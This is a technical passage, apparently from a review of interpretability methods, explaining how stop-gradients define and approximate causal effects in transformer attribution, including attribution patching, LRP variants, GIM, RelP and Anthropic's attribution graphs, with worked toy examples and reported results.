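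In a transformer, each path from a component to the logits either passes through or skips each later layer. With ten later layers, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 paths, and the gradient is the sum of their contributions. Stopping the gradient at one layer's output removes every path through that layer from the sum. Kramár and colleagues point out that clamping the layer's output to its clean value in the forward pass has the same effect on the gradient.

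The remaining gradient measures a local path-specific effect, meaning the effect of a very small change that travels only along the surviving paths, starting from the state where the gradient was computed. For the network with H = 2A, C = 4 − 1.5H and Y = H + C, the derivative of Y with respect to H is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, or 1 with C stopped. The prompt change raises H by 2, so the total effect is −1 and the direct effect is 2. These match the results from patching and clamping exactly because the network is linear.

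The first toy network is not linear, so its gradient depends on the run:

| Derivative of Y with respect to A | Clean run, A = 1 | Corrupted run, A = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct path | 7 | 4 |
| Path through M | 4 | 1 |
| Sum | 11 | 5 |

Because A changes by 1, these derivatives are also estimates of effects. The clean run gives the total direct effect (7) and the total indirect effect (4), and the corrupted run gives the pure direct effect (4) and the pure indirect effect (1). The total effect is 8, but the clean derivatives sum to 11 because both include the mediated interaction of 3, and the corrupted derivatives sum to 5 because neither includes it. *Integrated gradients*, which averages the gradient over many points between the two inputs, gives 5.5 for the direct path and 2.5 for the path through M. These sum to 8 because each path receives half the interaction.

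### Attribution patching

*Attribution patching*, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2022, uses the gradient to estimate the result of activation patching. For a mediator M, the estimate is

(M(a) − M(a')) · ∂Y/∂M

Attribution patching needs a forward pass on each prompt and one backward pass, after which each component's estimate is its gradient multiplied by its change in activation. Using the gradient from the clean run approximates noising, because the rest of the network is in its clean state, while using the gradient from the corrupted run approximates denoising. In the toy network, ∂Y/∂M is 1 + 3A and M changes by 1, so the estimate is 4 with the clean gradient and 1 with the corrupted gradient. These exactly equal the total and pure indirect effects, respectively, because Y is linear in M once A is fixed.

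If the product term is 3AM² instead, the clean gradient is 1 + 6AM = 13, but noising changes the output by only 10, because the slope at M = 2 is steeper than the average slope between 1 and 2. A researcher who gets a surprising result from attribution patching therefore has to consider its approximation error as well as its estimand.

Kramár and colleagues identify two situations in which the error makes an important component look unimportant. One is saturation. When a head chooses between two positions, its attention weight is a sigmoid function of the difference between their scores. If that difference is 6 on the clean prompt, the weight on the first position is 0.998 and the slope is only about 0.0025. A corrupted query that changes the difference to −6 would shift 0.995 of the attention to the other position, but the gradient predicts a shift of only about 0.03.

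The remedy is to recompute the softmax exactly with the replacement query or key and to use gradients only from the attention weights onward. This improves the approximation without changing the estimand.

The other situation is when paths nearly cancel, as they do under self-repair. Suppose a component has a direct effect of 10 and an indirect effect of −9, so its total effect is 1. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total effect is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, a tenth of the right value.

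To find such components, Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass once per layer, each time setting the gradient through one layer to zero. They then average the absolute values of the estimates, dividing by one less than the number of layers because the run that drops the component's own layer gives 0. In the example, suppose the model has 11 layers, the component is in the first, and a single later layer does all the compensating. Dropping that later layer gives 10, and dropping any of the other nine gives 0.1. The average is (10 + 0.9)/10 = 1.09, large enough for the component to pass a screening.

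That 1.09 is close to the true effect only by luck. Each backward pass estimates a different path-specific effect, and their average absolute value does not estimate the total indirect effect. This is acceptable for Kramár and colleagues, who use the scores to decide which components to patch properly. The scores would be harder to interpret if a study reported them as effect sizes.

They call the combination of both remedies AtP\*. In Pythia-12B, the three neurons whose rankings improved most when they dropped layers had ratios of direct to total effect of 5.35, 12.2 and 0. The median was 0.77 among neurons that had any direct effect. The first two ratios fit the cancellation explanation well. The third neuron has no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect paths.

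On the indirect-object task, the AtP\* rankings matched noising results notably better than denoising results, and Kramár and colleagues had no satisfactory explanation for the difference.

### Normalization

Normalization is a clear example of how a stop-gradient changes an attribution. RMSNorm divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries. It is simpler than GPT-2's normalization, which subtracts the mean first. For x = (3, 4), the denominator is √((9 + 16)/2) ≈ 3.536, so the first coordinate of the output is 3/√12.5 ≈ 0.849.

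One common way to attribute an output is *gradient times input*, which multiplies each coordinate by its gradient. This corresponds to attribution patching with zero as the corrupted value. With the denominator r frozen, the first output coordinate is just x₁/3.536, so x₁ receives all 0.849 and x₂ receives nothing. Without the freeze, the gradients are

∂y₁/∂x₁ = 1/r − x₁²/(2r³) = 0.181
∂y₁/∂x₂ = −x₁x₂/(2r³) = −0.136

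and multiplying by 3 and 4 gives 0.543 and −0.543. A researcher could also delete each coordinate and recompute everything. Setting x₁ to 0 lowers the output to 0, and setting x₂ to 0 raises it to 1.414.

| Contribution to the first output coordinate | x₁ = 3 | x₂ = 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input, denominator frozen | 0.849 | 0 | 0.849 |
| Gradient times input, full | 0.543 | −0.543 | 0 |
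| Drop in output on deletion | 0.849 | −0.566 | 0.283 |

The second row contains a zero because the output doesn't depend on the vector's length. Multiplying the whole vector by 1.1 also multiplies the denominator by 1.1, so the output stays the same. The slope of the output in the direction of x is therefore zero, and that slope is the sum of gradient times input. *LibraGrad* (Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar, 2024) proves that the same holds for LayerNorm, the kind of normalization in GPT-2, as the small constant that prevents division by zero goes to zero.

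They regard this as a failure of the full gradient, because they want attributions (including those for bias terms) to sum to the output. Treating the denominator as a constant restores that sum. But the full gradient correctly reflects that scaling up everything in the residual stream leaves the normalized output unchanged. Whether the zero is a defect depends on whether the researcher wants to divide the output among its sources or predict how the output would respond to a change.

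Freezing the denominator can make a gradient better at predicting a patch's effect, even when the model recomputes the denominator after the patch. Suppose a patch replaces (3, 4) with (4, 3), which has the same length. The first output coordinate rises by 0.283. The frozen gradient predicts exactly this rise, while the full gradient predicts 0.317. If the patch stretches the vector to (3.3, 4.4), the output stays the same. The full gradient correctly predicts no change, but the frozen gradient predicts a rise of 0.085.

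Kramár and colleagues work out when each version is more accurate in a model that consists only of normalization. Freezing helps whenever the patch leaves the vector's length unchanged. It also helps when the old and new vectors are more than 60 degrees apart, except in some cases where the new vector is more than twice as long. Freezing usually hurts when the new vector is close to the old one. They conclude, without testing it on real models, that freezing will generally be unhelpful for patching single heads or neurons, which change the stream only a little, and probably useful for patching the whole residual stream.

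A stop-gradient can therefore either define a different effect, one that excludes rescaling, or reduce the error in estimating an effect that includes it. The results look the same either way, so a method's description has to include the purpose of its stop-gradients.

### Attention patterns and values

Writing pⱼ for a head's attention weight on position j and vⱼ for the value there, the product rule for the head's output gives

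change in output = Σⱼ pⱼ · (change in vⱼ) + Σⱼ vⱼ · (change in pⱼ)

for a small change. The first sum describes a change in what the head copies, and the second describes a change in where it attends. A stop-gradient on the pattern deletes the second sum.

A name mover head might put 0.8 of its attention on "Mary", whose value adds 1 to the logit difference, and 0.2 on "John", whose value subtracts 1. The head then contributes 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 to the logit difference. An S-inhibition head changes the name mover's query, and so its attention scores. Raising Mary's score increases Mary's weight at a rate of 0.8 · 0.2 = 0.16 and reduces John's at the same rate, so the contribution rises at a rate of 0.32. If the attention pattern is frozen, this rate is 0, and the method gives the S-inhibition head no credit for its main function.

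Methods based on *layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP) differ in whether they freeze the attention pattern. LRP starts with the output and divides it layer by layer among the inputs, in proportion to their contributions, so that the total stays the same. CP-LRP (2022) treats the pattern as constant and assigns the whole amount to the values. For the name mover above, Mary's value gets 0.8 and John's gets −0.2. AttnLRP (2024) splits the amount equally between the values and the pattern, so Mary's value and attention weight get 0.4 each, and John's get −0.1 each. It then passes the pattern's share back through the softmax to the queries and keys.

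AttnLRP is close to an ordinary gradient method, though it is described in different vocabulary. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) derives AttnLRP's softmax rule from gradient times input, and shows that implementing the method only requires modifying the backward pass at products, normalization and activation functions. CP-LRP and AttnLRP therefore differ largely in which derivatives they keep.

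*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared both methods with *leave-one-out*, which deletes one input feature and measures the change in the output. The tests used BERT, an older language model, on two datasets of movie reviews. CP-LRP correlated better with leave-one-out. Treating the pattern as constant helped most in the middle and later layers, while passing relevance through the pattern could be better in the early layers.

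They suspect that the softmax derivative is a poor guide to large changes such as deletions, which is the saturation problem again. If so, CP-LRP may do better only because leaving the attention pattern out does less harm than estimating its effect badly, and its advantage doesn't show that attention patterns are unimportant.

### Gates and other products

MLPs contain similar products. GPT-2's activation function, GELU, multiplies its input x by Φ(x), the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Φ(x) acts as a gate, close to 1 when x is large and close to 0 when x is very negative. Some methods treat this gate as a constant.

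At x = 1, the output and the frozen gradient are both 0.841. The full gradient is 1.083 because it includes the increase in the gate's value as x grows. Setting x to 0 lowers the output by 0.841, exactly as the frozen gradient predicts, because the function is x times a gate and its output at x = 0 is always zero. But if a patch moves x from 1 to 2, the output rises by 1.113, which is much closer to the full gradient's prediction. Attribution patching compares two prompts rather than setting x to 0, so the frozen gradient is not guaranteed to be exact there.

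Many newer models have gated MLPs, which multiply the outputs of two branches. For such products, the full gradient overcounts the input's effect. Edin and colleagues illustrate this with the product of a query and a key. If the query is 4X and the key is 5X, then at X = 3 they are 12 and 15, and their product is 180. Setting X to 0 removes all 180, but gradient times input gives 360. Mehri and colleagues prove that this doubling occurs whenever both factors are proportional to their input, or to their inputs and biases together.

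The doubling has the same cause as the overshoot in the toy network, where the clean gradient gave 11 instead of 8. Each path's derivative includes the whole interaction, and in a pure product the interaction is the entire effect.

A common correction halves the gradient through a product. Applied to X, it gives the right total of 180. For the query alone, it gives 90, which matches neither noising nor denoising. Replacing the query with zero while the key stays at 15 (noising) removes 180, and restoring the query while the key is zero (denoising) adds nothing. The halved gradient is the average of these two effects, so the rule splits the interaction equally between query and key by convention.

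The halving convention can fail for individual components. Suppose one head supplies the whole query and contributes nothing to the key. Removing that head eliminates all 180. The ordinary gradient also gives 180, but the halved gradient gives 90. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that dividing by two is too coarse when a component feeds one factor more than the other.

Halving also makes the attribution depend on how a programmer writes the calculation. An example from You and colleagues is the function x₁x₂x₃ at (2, 3, 4), where the output is 24. The rule assigns 6, 6 and 12 if the network computes (x₁x₂)x₃, but 12, 6 and 6 if it computes x₁(x₂x₃). The two networks have identical outputs and gradients on every input, and deleting any one factor removes all 24 in both.

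### Methods that combine several freezes

| Method | Normalization denominator | Attention pattern | GELU or similar gate | Product of two branches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | full gradient | full gradient | full gradient | full gradient |
| LibraGrad and RelP | frozen | frozen | frozen | halved |
| GIM | frozen | modified softmax gradient | full gradient | halved, also within attention |

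*RelP* (Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) keeps the activation difference from attribution patching but replaces the gradient with one that follows LRP rules. They tested it on 100 indirect-object prompt pairs in eight models, using activation patching as the standard. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with activation patching was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP.

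This result is surprising because activation patching lets the normalization, attention patterns and gates all recompute, yet a gradient that ignores those changes predicted the outcome far better than the exact gradient did. The exact gradient is accurate only for tiny changes, and a patch is a large one. Jafari and colleagues attribute the improvement to removing the derivatives through strongly curved functions, which can add more error than information in a deep network.

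Despite the high correlation, RelP may be inaccurate for some components. It freezes the attention pattern, so it omits any effect that an S-inhibition head has through a name mover head's query. RelP improved on attribution patching most for MLP outputs and the residual stream, and less for attention outputs.

Studies also differ in which prompt they use to compute the RelP gradient. Jafari and colleagues define RelP with the gradient on the prompt that shows the behavior, which corresponds to noising. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) computes the gradient on the corrupted prompt, which corresponds to denoising. Both studies call the method RelP, but their scores are not comparable.

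*Gradient Interaction Modifications* (GIM), the method of Edin and colleagues, freezes the normalization denominator and halves products, but lets the gradient pass through the softmax. The difficulty there is the softmax compensation described earlier, where two positions carry the same information and either can replace the other. In their notation, sⱼ is the attention weight on position j and gⱼ is the gradient of the output with respect to that weight. The gradient with respect to the attention score is

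sⱼ · Σₖ sₖ(gⱼ − gₖ)

If every position with substantial weight has the same g, the differences vanish and so does the gradient. Edin and colleagues used a numerical cutoff for "the same" and found such cases in every input they examined, with an average of 65 to 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset.

GIM recomputes the softmax at a higher temperature during the backward pass, which makes the attention weights more even. For example, if the weights are 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01, a temperature of 2 changes them to 0.467, 0.467 and 0.066. If only the first two positions carry the relevant information, the third position, which differs from them, now has more weight, so the gradient no longer nearly vanishes. GIM does this to approximate the effect of changing several attention scores together, so it deliberately changes the estimand from a single effect to a joint one.

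Edin and colleagues tested GIM on a benchmark for finding circuits. One of the benchmark's scores measures how much of the model's performance a circuit retains, averaged over circuits of different sizes. GIM averaged 2.13 across the tasks and models, compared with 1.56 for the best version based on integrated gradients, 0.93 for ordinary attribution patching of connections, and 0.27 for random choice. A score above 1 means the circuits do better than the full model on average, which can happen when they leave out components that reduce its performance. On a second score, which measures how closely a circuit matches the full model, GIM was only about as good as integrated gradients.

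They also removed each modification in turn and tested the method on the easier task of identifying important input tokens. The table shows how far the model's prediction fell when they deleted the tokens the method ranked highest, so a larger drop is better. The dataset, BoolQ, consists of yes-or-no questions about a passage.

| | Gemma-2 2B | Llama-3.2 1B | Qwen-2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full GIM | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
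| Without frozen normalization | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.67 |
| Without halved products | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| Without the modified softmax | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.66 |

On this test, most of the benefit comes from the treatment of normalization and products. The softmax change, which motivated the method, matters much less. Even for one model, the value of a freeze depends on the test. In Qwen-2.5 3B, freezing the normalization lowered the score on this test for five of the six datasets and made no difference on the sixth. A companion score measures how well the top-ranked tokens support the prediction on their own, and the same freeze improved it on five of the six.

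Comparisons on image models are similarly mixed. Mehri and colleagues measured how quickly an image classifier's accuracy fell as they covered the parts of the image a method ranked highest. Averaged over four datasets, their freezes raised one gradient method's score from 48.1 to 62.8, but raised plain gradient times input's score only from 37.0 to 38.1. On a dataset of X-rays, they lowered gradient times input's score from 25.5 to 21.6. In the same test, AttnLRP averaged 40.6 and CP-LRP 33.9, the reverse of their order in You and colleagues' leave-one-out comparison.

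*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) reports a localization score, which rewards attributions that fall on the right part of the image. The value-only rule, which sends all attribution through the values, scored 0.711, and the full gradient through attention scored 0.624. The comparison used settings that already gave the best localization, so it may favor the value-only rule. Localization is also a weak test of causal claims, since a model can rely on the background.

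### Direct effects between pieces of the weights

Stop-gradients can also isolate a single connection. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) splits the weight matrices of a small four-layer language model into thousands of simple pieces called subcomponents. Each subcomponent responds to a single direction in its input and produces output along a single direction. Its activation is the amount of the input direction present.

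To draw a graph of how these pieces influence one another on a prompt, Bushnaq and colleagues need the direct effect of a source on a target. An ordinary derivative would also include the routes through every subcomponent in between. Looking only at adjacent layers wouldn't help, because the residual stream lets a direct effect skip several layers. They therefore stop the gradient at every subcomponent except the source and compute

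attribution = (derivative of target with respect to source, others stopped) · source activation · source importance

The importance measures how necessary the source is to the model on this prompt, so an unnecessary source contributes nothing.

The stops apply only to subcomponents, so a key subcomponent can still affect the attention output through the softmax, and a subcomponent in an MLP's first matrix can still affect the second matrix through the activation function. A "direct" effect is therefore one that passes through no other subcomponent, though it may pass through a strongly nonlinear function. Other graph methods also freeze the attention pattern and normalization so that each connection becomes linear. Bushnaq and colleagues warn that their attributions are only local and that saturated softmax functions can make them misleading.

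The main example is the sentence "The princess lost her crown", in which the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The strongest attribution to "her" came from a subcomponent of the last attention layer. Ablating that subcomponent changed the model's top prediction to "his", so in this case the local estimate identified a subcomponent with a large effect.

Multiplying by the source's activation compares the source with zero, so, like zero ablation, it can give a high score to a component whose output differs little between prompts. When the model closes an angle bracket, one subcomponent of the last attention layer has very high attributions to many later subcomponents, and ablating it destroys the prediction. Bushnaq and colleagues think it mostly sets the typical size of activations. Ablating that layer's other output subcomponents lowered the probability of the closing bracket only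 from 0.547 to 0.498. A comparison with a matched prompt would probably give the first subcomponent a much lower score, since its output would be similar on both prompts.

### Whether ablation can decide which freeze is right

Researchers usually defend a backward rule by showing that it agrees with ablation. This is a good test of whether the rule predicts that particular ablation, but it can't settle what to hold fixed, because the ablation also requires choosing what to hold fixed.

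In the normalization example, deleting each of the two coordinates in turn gave 0.849 and −0.566. The frozen gradient is exact for the first coordinate but gives 0 for the second. The full gradient is close for the second, at −0.543, but too low for the first. If the experimenter also freezes the denominator during each deletion, the results become 0.849 and 0, and the frozen gradient is exact for both.

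Removing one input at a time is also a different experiment from removing many. AttnLRP did better than CP-LRP when Mehri and colleagues covered more and more of an image, but worse when You and colleagues deleted single features. The two studies also used different models and data, so the type of ablation may not be the only reason the results differ. But You and colleagues note the same split in earlier work, with CP-LRP lagging behind AttnLRP on tests that insert or delete features in order of importance, despite matching leave-one-out better.

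The circuit benchmark gives the clearest evidence that the highest-scoring rule need not be the one that best approximates patching. The benchmark includes exact patching, which patches each connection individually and is what attribution patching of connections is meant to approximate. On multiple-choice questions in a small Qwen-2.5 model, exact patching and its gradient approximation both scored 0.85, while GIM scored 2.47. On the indirect-object task, GIM also beat exact patching in the same model, 2.02 to 1.21, but exact patching was slightly ahead in GPT-2, 2.30 to 2.24.

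In the Qwen model, a perfect estimate of each connection's individual effect would have scored worse than GIM on the benchmark. The benchmark removes many connections at once, so it may be better suited to the joint effects that GIM targets. Edin and colleagues write that the choice between single and joint effects depends on the causal question. They assume that a perturbation always changes all the interacting attention scores, an assumption they call naive.

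Some goals of attribution also conflict with ablation by design. If x₁x₂x₃ = 24, setting any one factor to zero lowers the product by 24, so the three ablation effects sum to 72. LRP requires the contributions to sum to 24, so they cannot all match the ablation effects. A mismatch is therefore not by itself evidence of an error in LRP, and contributions can sum to the output without predicting the effects of ablation.

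A more informative check is to run a forward intervention that freezes the same quantities as the gradient. Any remaining disagreement is approximation error. A researcher can reduce it by averaging gradients at points between the two states or by recomputing a saturated function exactly. Agreement doesn't show that the right quantities were frozen. For example, if a name mover's attention pattern is frozen, the gradient and the ablation both give zero effect for an S-inhibition head's main route to the output.

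## Attribution graphs: edges computed with attention and normalization frozen

An *attribution graph* is a diagram of how a language model computes one output on one prompt. Its nodes are units of the computation, and each edge is weighted by how much one node directly adds to another. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic developed the method in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). They put stop-gradients on attention patterns, normalization denominators and MLP outputs. Holding these quantities fixed gives each edge an exact but narrow causal meaning, and the usual checks on the graphs also hold some of them fixed.

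### Replacing MLPs with features

A single MLP neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, which makes a graph of neurons hard to read. Ameisen and colleagues therefore train a *transcoder*, a separate network that predicts an MLP's output from its input. It has far more units, called *features*, than the MLP has neurons, but only a few are active at a time, and many respond to something recognizable, such as the word "digital". In their *cross-layer* version, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

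A feature's *pre-activation* is the dot product of the residual stream with the feature's encoder vector. The feature's activation equals the pre-activation if that exceeds a threshold, and is zero otherwise. An active feature adds its decoder vectors, multiplied by its activation, to the predicted MLP outputs.

The largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with about 88 active per token and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic chat model, had 30 million features, with 235 active per token and an error of 21.7%.

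Getting from a transcoder to a graph takes five steps:

1. Put the transcoder in place of the MLPs. In the 18-layer model, this *replacement model* chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts.
2. Run the original model on the prompt of interest. Record its attention patterns, its normalization denominators, and the gap between each real MLP output and the transcoder's prediction.
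3. Add the gaps back as constant *error terms*, and freeze the patterns and denominators. On this prompt, the resulting *local replacement model* has exactly the same logits as the original.
4. Compute the edges with backward passes, one for each target node.
5. Delete the nodes and edges with little influence on the output. This typically removes about nine-tenths of the nodes.

The exact match in step 3 is not evidence that the transcoder is good. A transcoder whose features never activated would also produce an exact match, because the error terms would then contain every MLP output in full.

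### An edge is a controlled direct effect

The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is

A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t)

where a_s is the source's activation and w(s→t) is the derivative of the target's pre-activation with respect to a_s, with the three stop-gradients in place. Written out,

w(s→t) = Σ_ℓ (decoder of s at layer ℓ)ᵀ · J_ℓ · (encoder of t)

The sum runs from the source's layer to the layer before the target's. The matrix J_ℓ maps a change in the residual stream at the source's position to the resulting change at the target's layer and position. It is a sum over paths. At each layer, a path either stays in the residual stream or passes through an attention head, which multiplies the vector by W_OV and by the recorded attention weight.

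The target's pre-activation, h_t, is the sum of its incoming edges from features, token embeddings and error terms. Suppose an experimenter sets the source to zero and holds every other feature, error term, attention pattern and denominator at its value on this prompt. If m stands for all those held values, h_t falls by

h_t(a_s, m) − h_t(0, m) = A(s→t)

This is a controlled direct effect, with the source feature as the treatment and the target's pre-activation as the outcome. Since the values in m come from a run in which the source was active, it is also the source's total direct effect.

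The size of an edge depends on the frozen attention weights and normalization denominators, because they multiply or divide the source feature's contribution. The other features' values don't affect it, because their contributions are only added to the source's. An edge between two positions can therefore be large on one prompt and almost zero on another where no attention head connects them, even if the source feature is equally active on both.

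The comparison value is zero, as in zero ablation. Zero is less of a problem for a transcoder feature than for an attention head, because a feature is inactive most of the time, so later components often receive nothing from it.

An edge predicts the change in the target's pre-activation, not in its activation. If the target's threshold is 1 and its pre-activation is 1.2, removing a source with an edge of 0.5 lowers the pre-activation to 0.7. This is below the threshold, so the activation falls from 1.2 to 0.

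### What the graph leaves out

Ameisen and colleagues illustrate the cost of freezing attention with this prompt:

*I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt*

When "Aunt" appears a second time, Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph has strong edges from "Sally" features on the earlier "Sally" to "say Sally" features and to the output. These edges show that the model copied the name, but not why any head attended to that word instead of another. A head probably attended to it because "Sally" followed the first "Aunt", which is the pattern an induction head detects.

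An invented example shows how the omission arises. Suppose one head attends from the second "Aunt" to "Sally" with weight 0.8. A "Sally" feature has activation 2, and the head multiplies this by the attention weight and passes the result to a "say Sally" feature. An "Aunt" feature at the final position contributes only to the head's query. Without it, the attention weight would be 0.1.

| Feature removed | Drop in "say Sally", attention frozen | Drop in "say Sally", attention recomputed |
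|---|---|---|
| "Sally" | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| "Aunt" | 0 | 1.4 |

The "Aunt" feature has no edge to "say Sally", although removing it would reduce the pre-activation of "say Sally" by seven-eighths. The missing edge is correct because the controlled direct effect is zero, but the word "Aunt" still affects the model's computation.

The same thing happens in a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. The graph traces the answer "B" back to the letter B in the list of options, but leaves out how the model recognized 1945 as the right year. Ameisen and colleagues report many cases in which frozen attention makes the graphs "essentially useless", and they chose their case studies from prompts where attention was not central. The success of those studies is therefore weak evidence about how often the omission matters.

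Other gaps come from the transcoder. Error terms have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so tracing backward stops when it reaches one. When a user asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware in scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, and the researchers could not trace the origin of the refusal. The graph also includes only active features by default, so it omits features that mattered because they were suppressed.

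### Constrained patching

To test a graph, Ameisen and colleagues change features in the original model and look for the effects the graph predicts. Because a cross-layer feature writes to many layers, adding its decoder vector at each one during a run could count its effect twice. The change at layer 2 may already cause part of the change at layer 3. *Constrained patching* avoids the problem:

1. Run the model normally, recording its MLP outputs and attention patterns.
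2. Choose a range of layers and calculate what the MLP outputs there would be if the feature had a different activation, often the negative of its original value.
3. Run the model from the end of the range with those MLP outputs in place. Later MLPs recompute, but all attention patterns keep their recorded values.

Under constrained patching, MLP outputs inside the range cannot change in response to the patch. *Iterative patching* recomputes the features in the range, so it includes knock-on effects there, but it also accumulates errors because it repeatedly translates between the residual stream and features. Ameisen and colleagues prefer constrained patching for testing individual edges.

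This check is only partly independent of the graph. When attention is frozen, the experiment is almost guaranteed to confirm direct edges because it uses the same decoder vectors, attention weights and encoders as the edge calculation. If feature A excites B and B excites C in the graph, inhibiting A will inhibit B almost automatically. C's response is the informative result because it depends on how the real MLPs react.

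A confirmed chain is therefore evidence that the transcoder imitates the MLPs well, but not that freezing attention is harmless, because the graph and the experiment both omit any effect that A has by changing where heads attend. An experimenter could measure that effect by repeating the patch with attention recomputed and subtracting one result from the other.

Some of the results would still have been hard to predict without a graph. On the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku shows separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size of the sum. When Ameisen and colleagues inhibited the features for the final digit 6, the model confidently answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit became 8, as in 9 + 9. But inhibiting the features for the final digit 9 gave 91, not the 92 we would expect by the same reasoning, since 6 + 6 ends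 in 2.

The researchers also had considerable freedom in how they ran the experiments. They usually changed groups of features together, and for each group they used the layer range that suppressed the output most. Setting features to zero often had too little effect, so they used negative multiples of the original activation. In a prompt that the model completes with the invented acronym "DAG", inhibiting the "say _A" group did little at a factor of −1 but had a visible effect at −5. These tests can confirm the direction of an effect but are much weaker evidence of its size.

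### How well graphs predict perturbations

For a more systematic test, Ameisen and colleagues compared the graph's *influence* scores with the results of ablation. To calculate influence, they take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. If B is the resulting matrix, then

influence = B + B² + B³ + … = (I − B)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. The powers of B count paths of one step, two steps and so on.

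Influence measures how strongly two nodes are connected, not the causal effect of one on the other. Suppose a target receives +1 directly from a source, −1 from an intermediate feature that only the source activates, and +2 from elsewhere. Removing the source also removes the intermediate feature, so the target does not change. But the source's influence is ¼ + ¼ = ½, because influence is computed from absolute values and the two routes do not cancel. A component could therefore get a high score even if later layers undo its effect.

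On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graph and recorded the relative change in each later feature. The Spearman correlation between influence and the size of the change was 0.72, so the graph ranks the connections fairly well. The comparison ignores the direction of each change, and it used constrained patching over a three-layer range, so the limits described above apply. A feature's influence on the output also predicted the effect of ablating it better than its direct edge to the output did.

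A stricter test applies the same perturbation to the original model and the local replacement model, then compares how their internal states change. One layer after the perturbation, the two changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. If the error is relative to the squared length of the true change, a cosine of 0.8 means an error of at least 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. Most of the error at that layer therefore seems to come from direction, with the magnitude roughly right.

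The discrepancies compound over later layers. The direction of the change gradually becomes less accurate, while errors in its magnitude can become catastrophic, especially with larger transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalization denominators are the cause. In the original model, the denominators grow to correct for a perturbation that lengthens the residual stream, but in the local replacement model they stay fixed. The paper does not report an experiment that isolates the denominators' effect.

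They also froze attention patterns in the original model for this comparison. The 0.8 therefore measures how well the transcoder and the frozen denominators reproduce a model with fixed attention. Agreement with an ordinary run, where attention can change, could be lower.

### Explaining attention scores with pairs of features

Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, restored part of the missing information. Before the softmax, a head's attention score for two positions is

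score = x_qᵀ · W_QK · x_k

where x_q and x_k are the residual streams at the query and key positions and W_QK is a fixed matrix. If each stream is a sum of features, a bias and an error, multiplying out the product gives one term for every pair of query and key components. For two features with activations a_i and a_j and vectors v_i and v_j, the term is a_i a_j · v_iᵀ W_QK v_j. Kamath and colleagues call these terms *QK attributions*.

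They also need to know which heads carry each edge, so that they can explain the right attention scores. This is difficult in a transcoder graph because one edge can combine many paths. If there are ten layers in between, with 12 heads each, a path can go through any one head or skip the layer at each step, which gives 13¹⁰, or about 138 billion, possible paths. Kamath and colleagues instead decompose the residual stream into features at every layer and draw edges only between adjacent layers. Each attention path then goes through only one head, so they can calculate every head's share of an edge. However, the edges now pass through the real MLPs, so they are no longer exactly linear and may be valid only very close to the original prompt.

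In the "Aunt Sally" example, this method fills in the missing steps. At the word "Sally", some heads have queries that respond to first names and keys that respond to titles such as "Aunt". They carry information from "Aunt" to "Sally", where a feature for the names of aunts and uncles becomes active. At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to "Sally" because their keys respond to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the aunt-or-uncle feature from the keys of these later heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names.

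This experiment also directly compares frozen and unfrozen attention. Kamath and colleagues had to steer roughly 3–10% of the model's heads to change the answer, but fewer than half as many when they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads. They suspect the difference is due to self-repair, in which later heads start attending to "Sally" when the steered heads stop.

The difference suggests that validating a graph while attention is frozen can overstate how much the unconstrained model depends on a feature. The finding comes from a footnote about one prompt and compares numbers of heads, so it doesn't show how large the overstatement usually is.

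The additional information can substantially change the explanation. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. The features on "banana" that fed the two answers did not explain the difference, but Kamath and colleagues found that different attention heads carried the information. One set attended to "banana" when the stated color matched, and another when it did not. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the queries of both sets of heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No".

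QK attributions explain attention scores before the softmax. The softmax normalizes these scores across positions, so a feature that adds 2 to every position's score gets a large attribution but leaves the attention pattern unchanged. The method calculates scores for all positions, but researchers still have to find the important competing positions by hand.

### Attention-causal communication

Another approach treats the attention weight as the outcome to explain. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, study cases where a head attends strongly from one position to another. They look for a small set of earlier components and a small set of residual stream directions without which the head would not have attended there. They find candidate directions with a singular value decomposition of the head's query-key matrix, which breaks the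 matrix into pairs of matching query and key directions.

The original method, from Franco and Crovella's poster *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, replaces the softmax with *relative attention*, the chosen position's score minus the average score of the others. This is linear and easy to divide among components, but it can credit the wrong ones. A component that lowers the scores of positions that already get almost no attention raises the relative attention while barely changing the real attention weight.

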